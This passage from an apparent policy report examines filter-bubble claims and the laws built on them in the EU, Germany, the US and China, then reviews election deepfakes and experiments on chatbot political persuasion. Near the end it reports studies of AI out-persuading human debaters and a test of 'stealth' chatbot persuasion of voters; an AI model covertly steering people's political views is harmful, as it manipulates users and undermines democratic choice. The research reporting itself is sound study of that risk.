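A company could treat narrow exposure as a risk to media pluralism, and polarisation as a risk to civic discourse. The legislators did not say whether either effect exists. Article 34 covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects". The Council of the European Union's text requires companies to weigh the severity and probability of each risk, using the best available scientific insights. Under the recital on mitigation, companies "may need to mitigate the negative effects of personalised recommendations", but the recital does not name those effects.

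The legislators therefore left a disputed empirical question to the companies, their auditors and the Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. One advantage over writing the theory into law is that companies can update their yearly assessments when new experiments appear. But a company can't easily tell how likely a harm must be before the Commission will expect it to act, and "foreseeable" can cover a harm that researchers have looked for and not found.

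Article 40 lets independent researchers who meet certain conditions obtain platforms' data through a national regulator, but only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. This responds to the complaint, which Pariser made in 2015 and Wagner in 2023, that research on platforms depended on the companies' permission.

The DSA is a poor example of a law built on the filter bubble claim, although politicians and campaigners often defended it as a response to filter bubbles. Most of it would still serve a purpose if filter bubbles turned out not to exist. Articles 27 and 38 would still be justified by choice and privacy, and Article 40 would still let researchers study other harms. Companies could drop narrow exposure from their risk assessments, but they would still have to cover illegal content, disinformation and risks to minors.

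### Microtargeting and the 2024 regulation

Microtargeting means using personal data to show different ads to narrowly defined groups. The fear about political microtargeting resembles Pariser's, because each voter may see messages that other voters never see and cannot challenge. Unlike a filter bubble, which is a side effect of ranking, political microtargeting is an attempt to change votes.

The claim became famous in 2018, when journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The company had advertised that it could tailor messages to voters' personalities. In 2020 the British data protection regulator reported that the company had mostly used common methods, and that some of its staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The company had misused data, but its sales pitch was weak evidence that it could influence voters.

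In 2020 the European Commission similarly wrote that microtargeting was "alleged" to have effects like those of filter bubbles, particularly during elections, but that the evidence of its impact on voters was "not consistently conclusive". The works it cited included one by the political scientist Alexander Coppock on the limited effects of political advertising. Coppock and two colleagues had run 59 experiments on American campaign ads and found small average effects that varied little with the message, the sender or the audience. If effects vary so little, campaigns have less to gain from matching ads to voters. But the experiments tested ordinary campaign ads, so they don't settle what highly personalised messages could do.

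The DSA bars platforms from targeting any kind of ad by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health, religion or political opinions, and from showing minors ads based on profiling. The reasons in the Council of the European Union's text include manipulation, disinformation and discrimination. The Commission had better evidence for discrimination than for the other two, since it could cite research on how ad systems deliver job ads.

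The EU went further in Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, adopted in March 2024. Most of its rules have applied since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label and identify who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person consented separately to its use for political advertising. They may not use sensitive data to profile people, or target anyone more than a year below voting age.

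In the recitals, the legislators say that campaigns divide voters into groups by their personal data and exploit their vulnerabilities, which fragments public debate and ultimately allows the manipulation of the electorate. This language is much firmer than the Commission's in 2020, although no decisive study had appeared in the meantime. The later null result from the Meta experiment on political ads doesn't refute the recitals, since it provides little evidence about ads aimed at undecided voters.

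The regulation has other, stronger grounds. Member states had different rules on political ads, which made cross-border campaigns difficult, and governments wanted to limit secret funding from abroad. The legislators also relied on the EU's power to protect personal data. Voters can reasonably object to a party using guesses about their religion, whether or not the resulting ad changes anyone's mind. The consent rule is therefore much easier to defend as data protection than as protection against a proven form of mass persuasion.

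### Germany's duty to protect diversity

The filter bubble claim had more influence in German media law, where it supported an existing constitutional principle. In July 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting. The court described a danger that online services would use algorithms to tailor content to people's interests, reinforcing like-minded opinions, and concluded that this made public broadcasting more important. It did not use the term "filter bubble", but its argument closely follows the first two links.

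German constitutional law also requires less proof than most systems would. The constitutional court has long held that legislators must protect diversity of opinion in advance, because the damage is hard to reverse once a few owners or services dominate public debate. A plausible danger can therefore justify a rule before anyone has shown actual harm.

Germany's federal states, which are responsible for media law, replaced their broadcasting treaty with the State Media Treaty in November 2020. It covers "media intermediaries", such as search engines and social networks, with an average of at least one million users a month in Germany. They must explain in understandable language the main criteria they use to select and rank content. They also may not discriminate against journalistic content, for instance by systematically departing from their published criteria to favour or disadvantage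 a publisher without good reason.

The ban on discrimination protects publishers, rather than users, from unfair treatment. It would apply to a search engine that pushed one newspaper down the rankings for everyone. But a feed that applied the same published criteria to every publisher would probably comply, even if those criteria gave conservatives conservative papers and liberals liberal ones. The filter bubble claim contributed to the general concern about diversity on which the treaty rests, but the treaty's main prohibition addresses the power of large platforms over the press.

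### An American bill finds a new purpose

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a United States bill, is the only one of these measures named after the theory. John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced it in October 2019 with support from both parties. Its official title describes an option to use platforms "without being manipulated by algorithms driven by user-specific data".

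The bill defines an "opaque algorithm" as one that ranks content using data about users that they did not expressly provide for that purpose, such as their browsing history. A large platform that uses one would have to tell its users and let them switch easily to a version that relies only on information they have deliberately provided, such as search terms and saved preferences.

None of this requires anyone to show that an algorithm has narrowed what people see. In 2019 Thune argued mainly that consumers should know how companies use personal data to influence their behaviour. He reintroduced the bill in June 2021, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives that November.

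By then the political argument was shifting towards harm to minors. In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In February 2022 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had both supported Thune's first bill, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. It aimed to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. One proposed safeguard would let minors limit personalised recommendations, or turn them off and see content in chronological order.

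The Senate's commerce committee then added Thune's bill to this one. According to the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee*, the committee supported the measure unanimously. (The web page carries the date 5 August 2026, but it describes Thune as a member of the committee rather than as Senate majority leader, his post since January 2025. It therefore probably refers to the committee's vote in July 2023.)

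The Office of Senator John Thune described a filter bubble as a "potential manipulation zone" created by secret algorithms. This differs greatly from Pariser's meaning, because it counts every feed that uses inferred data as a filter bubble, even one that shows its user a wide range of views. Thune also said that platforms use algorithms to "amplify or suppress" content, which is closer to a complaint about political bias. The term had come to mean personalised ranking in general, so evidence against Pariser's theory would not count against the bill.

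In July 2024 the Senate passed the package by 91 votes to 3. Thune's provisions still applied to users of all ages, although the case for the package was now mainly about children. The package lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 without a House vote. Its supporters reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act that May.

Some states adopted the same remedy on the new grounds alone. In June 2024 New York passed a law that bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and California passed a similar one in September. New York's definition of such a feed is close to Thune's definition of an "opaque algorithm", since both cover ranking based on user data and exempt what the user has asked to see.

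This change of purpose doesn't by itself discredit the remedy, because a chronological feed might help teenagers sleep even if it does little about polarisation. But the new purpose needs its own evidence. The Meta experiments measured adults' political attitudes, so their null results don't count against protecting children from compulsive use, and worries about teenagers' mental health don't strengthen the weak evidence on filter bubbles.

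### China and the "information cocoon"

China has come closest to ordering platforms to make feeds more varied. Its term for the problem, "information cocoon", comes from Sunstein, who used it in *Infotopia* (2006) for a setting in which people hear only what they choose and what comforts them. In Chinese debate the term came to describe what algorithms do to their users. The Western debate confused choice with personalisation in the same way.

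The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The rules require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags the software uses to describe their interests. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and encourage platforms to avoid showing the same kind of content repeatedly. The rules also cover minors, older people, delivery workers' schedules and unfair pricing.

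In November 2024 the regulator began a three-month campaign against misuse of algorithms and named information cocoons among its first targets. It told platforms to build safeguards against cocoons and make recommendations more varied, and it banned pushing very similar content to keep users hooked. The regulator treated narrow exposure as a problem in its own right, but linked it to addiction rather than to hostility between political groups.

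The Chinese government also has a reason that democratic governments would not accept. The 2022 rules require platforms to promote "mainstream" values and to use their algorithms to spread approved content. A law against filter bubbles can therefore make a feed cover more subjects while the political opinions in it stay as narrow as the censors want. Sunstein offered his diagnosis in defence of democracy, but a state that wants to decide what everyone sees can also use it.

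### The order of events

The timeline shows the laws alongside the claims and the main studies. The EU adopted the DSA nine months before the first Meta election papers came out, and the Chinese rules and the German treaty are older. Lawmakers in these cases could not have used the large experiments, but they could have used the studies from 2015 and 2016, which already gave reason to doubt that personalisation was the main cause of one-sided news. The political advertising regulation and the Senate's vote came after the first Meta papers, but both grew out of proposals from 2021 or earlier.

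| Year | Claims and studies | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Sunstein warns about people filtering their own news | |
| 2011 | Pariser popularises the term "filter bubble" | |
| 2013 | An EU expert group warns of insulated communities | |
| 2015–16 | Bakshy and colleagues find small effects of ranking on Facebook; Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues find little cause for worry | |
| 2018 | Cambridge Analytica scandal; Germany's constitutional court describes algorithms reinforcing like-minded opinions | |
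| 2019 | | Filter Bubble Transparency Act introduced in the US Senate |
| 2020 | The Commission calls the evidence on filter bubbles "debated" | Germany's State Media Treaty takes effect; the Commission proposes the DSA |
| 2021 | Haugen releases Facebook's internal research | Filter Bubble Transparency Act reintroduced; the Commission proposes rules on political ads |
| 2022 | | China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect; the EU adopts the DSA |
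| 2023 | First four Meta election papers | The DSA's duties begin to apply to the largest platforms |
| 2024 | Allcott and colleagues publish the experiment on leaving Facebook and Instagram | The EU adopts its political advertising regulation; New York and California restrict feeds for minors; the US Senate passes the children's package; China begins its campaign against information cocoons |
| 2025 | Piccardi and colleagues publish their experiment on hostile posts; Liu and colleagues find no detectable polarising effect of slanted YouTube recommendations | The US children's package lapses; most of the EU's political advertising rules begin to apply |
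| 2026 | Gauthier and colleagues find that X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right; Stray and colleagues find a small fall in polarisation from new rankings | |

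## Do the resulting rules fit the evidence?

The fourth link in the filter-bubble argument is that the proposed rule would undo the harm. None of the experiments so far shows that the EU's rules on feeds and political ads would reduce polarisation. The one that came closest to testing a rule gave people a chronological feed and found no significant effect. Most of the rules are still worth having, because they give people control over their feeds, protect personal data or let outsiders find out how platforms work. The duty on platforms to assess their own risks has been the most disappointing in practice. It suits an uncertain harm like polarisation, but the companies' published reports contain almost no measurements of that harm.

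| Rule | What would have to happen for it to reduce polarisation | Reasons for it that don't depend on filter bubbles |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | Many people switch, and the new feed changes their attitudes | Control over one's feed, privacy |
| Notices about ranking | People read them and change what they see | Holding platforms to what they publish |
| Risk assessments | Companies find the harm and reduce it | Illegal content, scams, harm to minors |
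| Limits on political ads | Targeted ads divide voters, and fewer of them reach people | Data protection, openness about funding |
| Data access for researchers | Better evidence leads to better remedies | Learning whether any of the claims are true |

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This option would reduce polarisation only if all four links held and many people chose it. The alternative is usually a chronological feed or a selection of popular posts, according to *Reclaiming the Algorithm* by Szymielewicz, who works for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon.

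The 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues is the closest thing to a trial of the chronological version. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by 43% and increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, but it did not noticeably change polarisation or the balance between like-minded and opposing sources.

Those percentages describe the make-up of the feed. People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. If they saw a fifth fewer posts, the total uncivil content they saw fell by more than half (0.57 × 0.79 = 0.45), while the total untrustworthy content rose by about a third (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34). The estimated rise in untrustworthy content could be too high, because Facebook's emergency measures may have temporarily cleaned up the normal feed. With the largest correction worked out earlier, the total would have risen by only about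 2% (4.4 / 3.4 × 0.79 = 1.02). A chronological feed therefore looks better for civility than for accuracy, and a legislator would have to decide which matters more.

The experiment is weak evidence about TikTok's alternative feed, which *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (The Star, 2023) described as showing videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Such a feed is less personalised, but it favours videos that are already popular.

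### How many people use it

Few figures on take-up are public. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls European take-up "modest" without giving a number, and Szymielewicz writes that few users choose the alternative and many of those switch back. The Commission does not seem to have figures either. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025, two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch.

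Older and indirect figures vary widely. In 2016, about 2% of users opted out of Twitter's new ranked timeline, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Twitter algorithmic timeline opt out rate*. But users had to search the settings to opt out, and some may not have noticed the change. In the 2023 experiment on X, where the two feeds were side by side, 24% of the American volunteers were already using the chronological one.

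Low take-up limits what the option can do for a whole country. Suppose 2% of users switch, and affective polarisation falls by 0.06 standard deviations in each of them, roughly the largest fall consistent with the Facebook result. The average across all users then falls by 0.0012 standard deviations. Even if the effect on society were 20 times larger, the top of the range that Cunningham guessed, the fall would be 0.024, or about one year's growth in American polarisation. With 24% take-up, the same assumptions give a large fall of 0.29. But they are very generous, since the effect on individuals in the experiment could not be distinguished from zero.

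The option may do more for people who choose it when they join, since switching off X's algorithm later did not reverse its effect.

### Unwanted or hidden?

Low take-up could mean that people don't want the alternative or that platforms make it hard to use. In a 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and 9% were opposed. People v. Big Tech, a campaign group, commissioned the poll and reported the result in *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*. Agreeing with a proposal in a survey is also much easier than using a duller feed.

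There is better evidence that design matters. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. Fabbri reports that on 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the non-profiled option easy to reach. Meta's auditors had been less critical, stating that the option on Facebook was "directly and easily accessible", as quoted in *Beyond the Checkbox*, a 2026 study of DSA audits.

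Meta changed the design on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the Dutch election that had made the case urgent. An appeal court upheld the order in March, and Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In the same month EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, filed a similar complaint about YouTube.

The Dutch ruling also makes it possible to measure how much the old design discouraged people. Dutch users now have a lasting choice that Meta does not offer in the rest of the EU, and Meta should have the figures to compare take-up in the Netherlands with take-up elsewhere.

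Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that a feed without ranking is worse. He told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that companies, brands and publishers fill the feed. The Next Web fairly replied that lower engagement is what the Australian government wants, but Mosseri also said satisfaction falls. In an earlier account of Instagram's tests, quoted by Social Media Today, he said that some people were happy with a feed of followed accounts but that, on average, people became less satisfied over time. His company has an interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, making the switch easier to find would raise take-up by less than campaigners hope.

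Australia will try a more forceful version. Its Parliament passed the legal framework on 25 November 2026, and GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the framework will take effect after 12 months. Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and ask which feed they want as their default. The prompt to new users fits the X result well, because it reaches them before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow.

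The case for all these rules does not depend on proof of polarisation. EDRi defends Article 38 on grounds of transparency and user autonomy, and the Amsterdam court treated the freedom to choose a recommender system as part of the freedom to gather information. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, complained that platforms have optimised their feeds "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

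Giving users control over their feeds can even reduce the variety of what they see. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) says the option ensures "you see only the content you want to interact with". That is close to the Daily Me that worried Sunstein. The option is a sensible consumer right, but the evidence would not justify forcing everyone onto a chronological feed to make them less polarised.

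### Notices about ranking

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. For this to reduce polarisation, people would have to read the explanation, understand it and change their habits. None of the experiments described earlier tested such an explanation. The closest comparison is a banner on YouTube reminding people of the benefits of news, which had no effect on what they watched.

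The notices may be more useful to journalists and researchers, but only if they are specific. Cooper and Chapman write in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* that the first audits showed platforms interpreting "main parameters" in different ways. They recommend publishing the weights as well as the input data. The earlier invented example of two posts shows why. With a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, the quarrelsome post ranked higher. If the two weights are swapped, the other post ranks higher, by 0.96 to 0.33. A notice that listed likes, replies and reports without their weights would be the same in both cases.

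A notice costs little and is useful even if filter bubbles don't exist. But without the algorithm's weights, no one can tell from a notice whether a platform rewards hostility, which the later experiments suggest is the more important question.

### Platforms' assessments of their own risks

Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to look for systemic risks every year and reduce the ones they find. Platforms have this duty whether or not any of the four links is true. Its defenders consider this a strength, because a precautionary duty to investigate is meant for harms that nobody has yet proved or ruled out.

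*Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not define "systemic risk" precisely, perhaps deliberately, and that it is hard to prove a platform caused a change in society. Some researchers it cites fear that requiring causal proof would exclude useful evidence. Others fear that a vague definition gives companies and the Commission too much discretion and could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech. EFF, an American digital rights group, has warned that the vagueness invites politicisation.

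The precautionary argument is sound only if the assessments reduce the uncertainty, and so far they have barely done so. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examined the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. It found no indicators of polarisation, no measures of the variety of content people saw and no rates of amplification for civic content. The companies mostly blamed disinformation and foreign interference on bad actors, and paid little attention to how they rank content themselves. Liberties and EPD are advocacy groups that want stricter enforcement. Their scores for each company, such as "very weak" for whether outsiders could assess Meta's measures, are matters of judgement, but their complaint about the missing figures is more objective.

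A company could reasonably cite the 2020 experiments and conclude that its feed has little short-term effect on polarisation. It would then need to explain why those results apply to its current ranking algorithm in Europe, and what it knows about longer-term effects.

Platforms probably know more than they publish. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. The assessments left out most of the documents' detailed data on compulsive use and late-night activity among minors. Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional "take a break" features. A company that lists an optional tool as a safeguard should have to say how many people use it.

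Many platforms already keep a holdout group, a set of users who don't receive new design changes, so that the company can compare them with everyone else. Cooper and Chapman suggest surveying these groups about politics over a year or more. This would help address the largest gap in the 2020 experiments, their short duration, but it still wouldn't capture effects that pass from one user to another.

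Regulators have given companies little direction. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, published its second yearly overview of systemic risks in July. The Board states that nothing in the overview is guidance on how to comply, and the overview does not identify any measure as good practice.

### What the Commission has enforced

The European Commission has begun to act against recommender systems, mainly because of harm to health. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this dangerous when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

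This is very close to the first link, because an algorithm narrows what a person sees, but the harm at issue is to mental health rather than politics. Fabbri describes a preliminary finding against Meta in July that also concerned compulsive use and included "highly personalised recommendations" among the causes. Neither finding is final, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

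Enforcement over elections has been more cautious. Szymielewicz calls the case against TikTok over Romania's 2024 presidential election an exception. In that case, the Commission has been investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated accounts from exploiting its recommender system to promote a candidate. Such manipulation would come from outside the platform and could happen even if the platform created no filter bubbles.

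The European Commission can demand that platforms assess how severe and how probable a risk is. In its preliminary finding on scam ads, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), it objected that Meta had not done this properly. If it applied the same standard to civic discourse, platforms would also have to estimate the probability and severity of polarisation. They might conclude that both are low, but outsiders could then check their reasoning.

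### Limits on political ads

The EU's 2024 regulation on political ads is based partly on the claim that targeted ads manipulate voters. In the Meta experiment, removing all political ads had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout. Limiting how campaigns target ads would probably not have much more effect, at least where campaigns advertise mostly to their own supporters, as they did during the experiment.

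The regulation has had a larger practical effect than its text suggests. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in autumn 2025 and blamed the regulation's requirements. The result resembles the experiment, but applied to everyone at once. New or small parties may have lost a cheap way to introduce themselves, and an experiment can't measure that loss if other people still see the ads.

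The rules on consent and sensitive data are still justified as privacy protection. Article 38 may extend that protection. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising, argues that the article also covers the systems that choose ads, which would require the largest platforms to let users turn off ads based on profiling altogether.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 depends least on the filter-bubble claim because it helps researchers gather evidence. Researchers can apply through a national regulator for data that platforms keep private, and they can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of reactions to them.

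Neither route works well yet. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta made it burdensome to request public data and left researchers with partial or unreliable results, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Szymielewicz describes the system for private data as still at an early stage.

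Even so, Article 40 improves on what Wagner called "independence by permission", because a regulator rather than the company decides which researchers qualify. But it only gives researchers a right to data and doesn't let them change anyone's feed, so it can help more with the first link than with the second. Researchers could partly get around this by requesting the results of experiments that platforms have already run, including comparisons with their holdout groups.

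## Did claims about AI persuasion and elections repeat the pattern?

Two claims about AI resemble the filter-bubble argument. One is that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) would disrupt elections. The other is that chatbots could change the political views of millions of people. Legislators acted on the deepfake claim while the evidence was thin, as they had with feeds, but this time the evidence came sooner. The first Meta election papers appeared twelve years after Pariser's book, while researchers counted the deepfakes of the 2024 elections within months.

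Forecasts that AI would seriously disrupt elections in 2024 were overstated. Early studies found that AI was no more persuasive than people, but those results now understate what chatbots can do, because chatbots have been more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. There is little evidence so far that someone could use this ability to swing an electorate unnoticed, though researchers have tested only a mild version of that claim.

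### Forecasts and counts

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. Almost three billion people were due to vote in that time. The Forum warned that false information, which generative AI would magnify, "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies".

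The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The experts judged how severe each risk was, not how likely it was. The Forum didn't define a radical disruption, so nobody can score the forecast precisely. The forecast also covered false information of every kind. The harms of AI, a separate category, ranked only 29th over the same two years.

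For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes" made without AI, such as slowed-down speeches, were seven times as common in the American election as AI-generated content.

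Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false content was always easier to make than to get in front of people, and that those who believe it mostly agreed with its message already. They had predicted this before the elections, which gave them a reason to defend it, but their cost estimates are easy to check. Their view also fits the best-known case, a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A voice impersonator could have made the recording, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under existing rules.

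Meta's figures support this. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reported Nick Clegg's statement that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation Meta's fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, gave a more worried account. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one, and IPIE classified 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of the cases weren't deceptive, because they judged what the makers intended, while IPIE recorded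 how media reports portrayed each incident. Neither team measured votes, and IPIE acknowledges that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure. Its total also averages only about four incidents per country.

All these counts exclude undetected fakes, including those that circulated in private messages, so they could miss a modest effect. A radical disruption of several national elections, however, would have been hard to overlook. Researchers quoted in Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* found no conclusive evidence that AI content had changed any major result, and worried more about public trust. One such worry is the "liar's dividend", in which a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a fake. This can happen without any deepfake, so counting deepfakes doesn't measure it.

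### The laws and the courts

Only five American states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024. *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that the total had reached 25 when Montana passed its law in 2025. The group's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* adds five more, all of which acted after the first counts of deepfake cases from 2024 were published. Congress has passed no such law.

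Most state laws on AI-generated election content require only a disclaimer on campaign material, usually just in the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. A few states, including Minnesota and Texas, ban deceptive deepfakes for some period.

California went further and lost in court. Its law AB 2839 prohibited "materially deceptive" images and audio that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, and let anyone who received them sue for damages. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, suspended the law, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). He blocked it permanently in August 2025.

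In its final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling reason to restrict speech and to restrict it as little as possible. Judge Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling reason, but found that California could have done so with a narrower law. AB 2839 punished deepfakes that might hurt a candidate, but not those that might help one. It also covered speech that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, which he called speculative.

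Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed, and both sides had filed their briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent one of the plaintiffs. A court has also blocked Hawaii's law.

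The Montana case shows that such a law can cover altered photographs on campaign flyers. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates, and three candidates complained. On 16 September 2026 a federal court stopped the state from enforcing its law against the committee, though not against anyone else, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that the order let the committee use AI-generated ads in that autumn's election. Like Mendez, the court accepted the aim of protecting elections but objected to the law's breadth.

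These courts did not have to decide how many votes a deepfake changes. Better evidence of harm would probably not have saved such broad laws, but a disclaimer requirement needs less justification because it leaves the speech in circulation.

It may also achieve less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved participants' views by almost 10 points, and labelling the messages as AI-generated made no difference, although most participants believed the label. This suggests that labels may not make AI-written arguments less persuasive, but it is weaker evidence about fake videos, where a label also tells viewers that the event may never have happened.

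### What 2026 added

Some experts had cautioned against being reassured by the 2024 elections. The Munich Security Conference saw "no reason for complacency", because AI content was spreading and tools for persuasion were improving. IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, argued in *Brave New Ballot* that early evidence of limited effects did not justify less vigilance.

They were right about the volume. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported that by August 2026, AI-generated attack ads were "rampant" ahead of the American midterm elections and that candidates across the political spectrum used them. A legal overview from June, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), described campaigns using imitations almost indistinguishable from real people. The typical user in these accounts is a campaign or political committee, whereas the 2024 forecasts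 expected anonymous hoaxers. But these reports don't show whether the ads work, and earlier experiments on ordinary American campaign ads found small effects.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

The evidence on persuasion by chatbots is much better, because researchers can test it in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The software assigned the partner at random, and participants weren't told whether it was a human or one of several leading models. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

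The team set the humans up to perform well. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

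| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

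The fourth experiment measured behaviour, using small amounts of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%, which made the AI about three times as effective.

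Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) among the 2,782 who answered. The human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

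The result also holds beyond British policy questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. The claim that AI can out-persuade skilled people in text is therefore well supported. These studies did not test spoken conversation or arguments between people who know and trust each other.

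### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion enforces exposure in this way. A company that wanted to steer its users could not force them to have such conversations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service to find out what would happen without that condition. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting comfortable with the service. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks and paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week on subjects of their choice.

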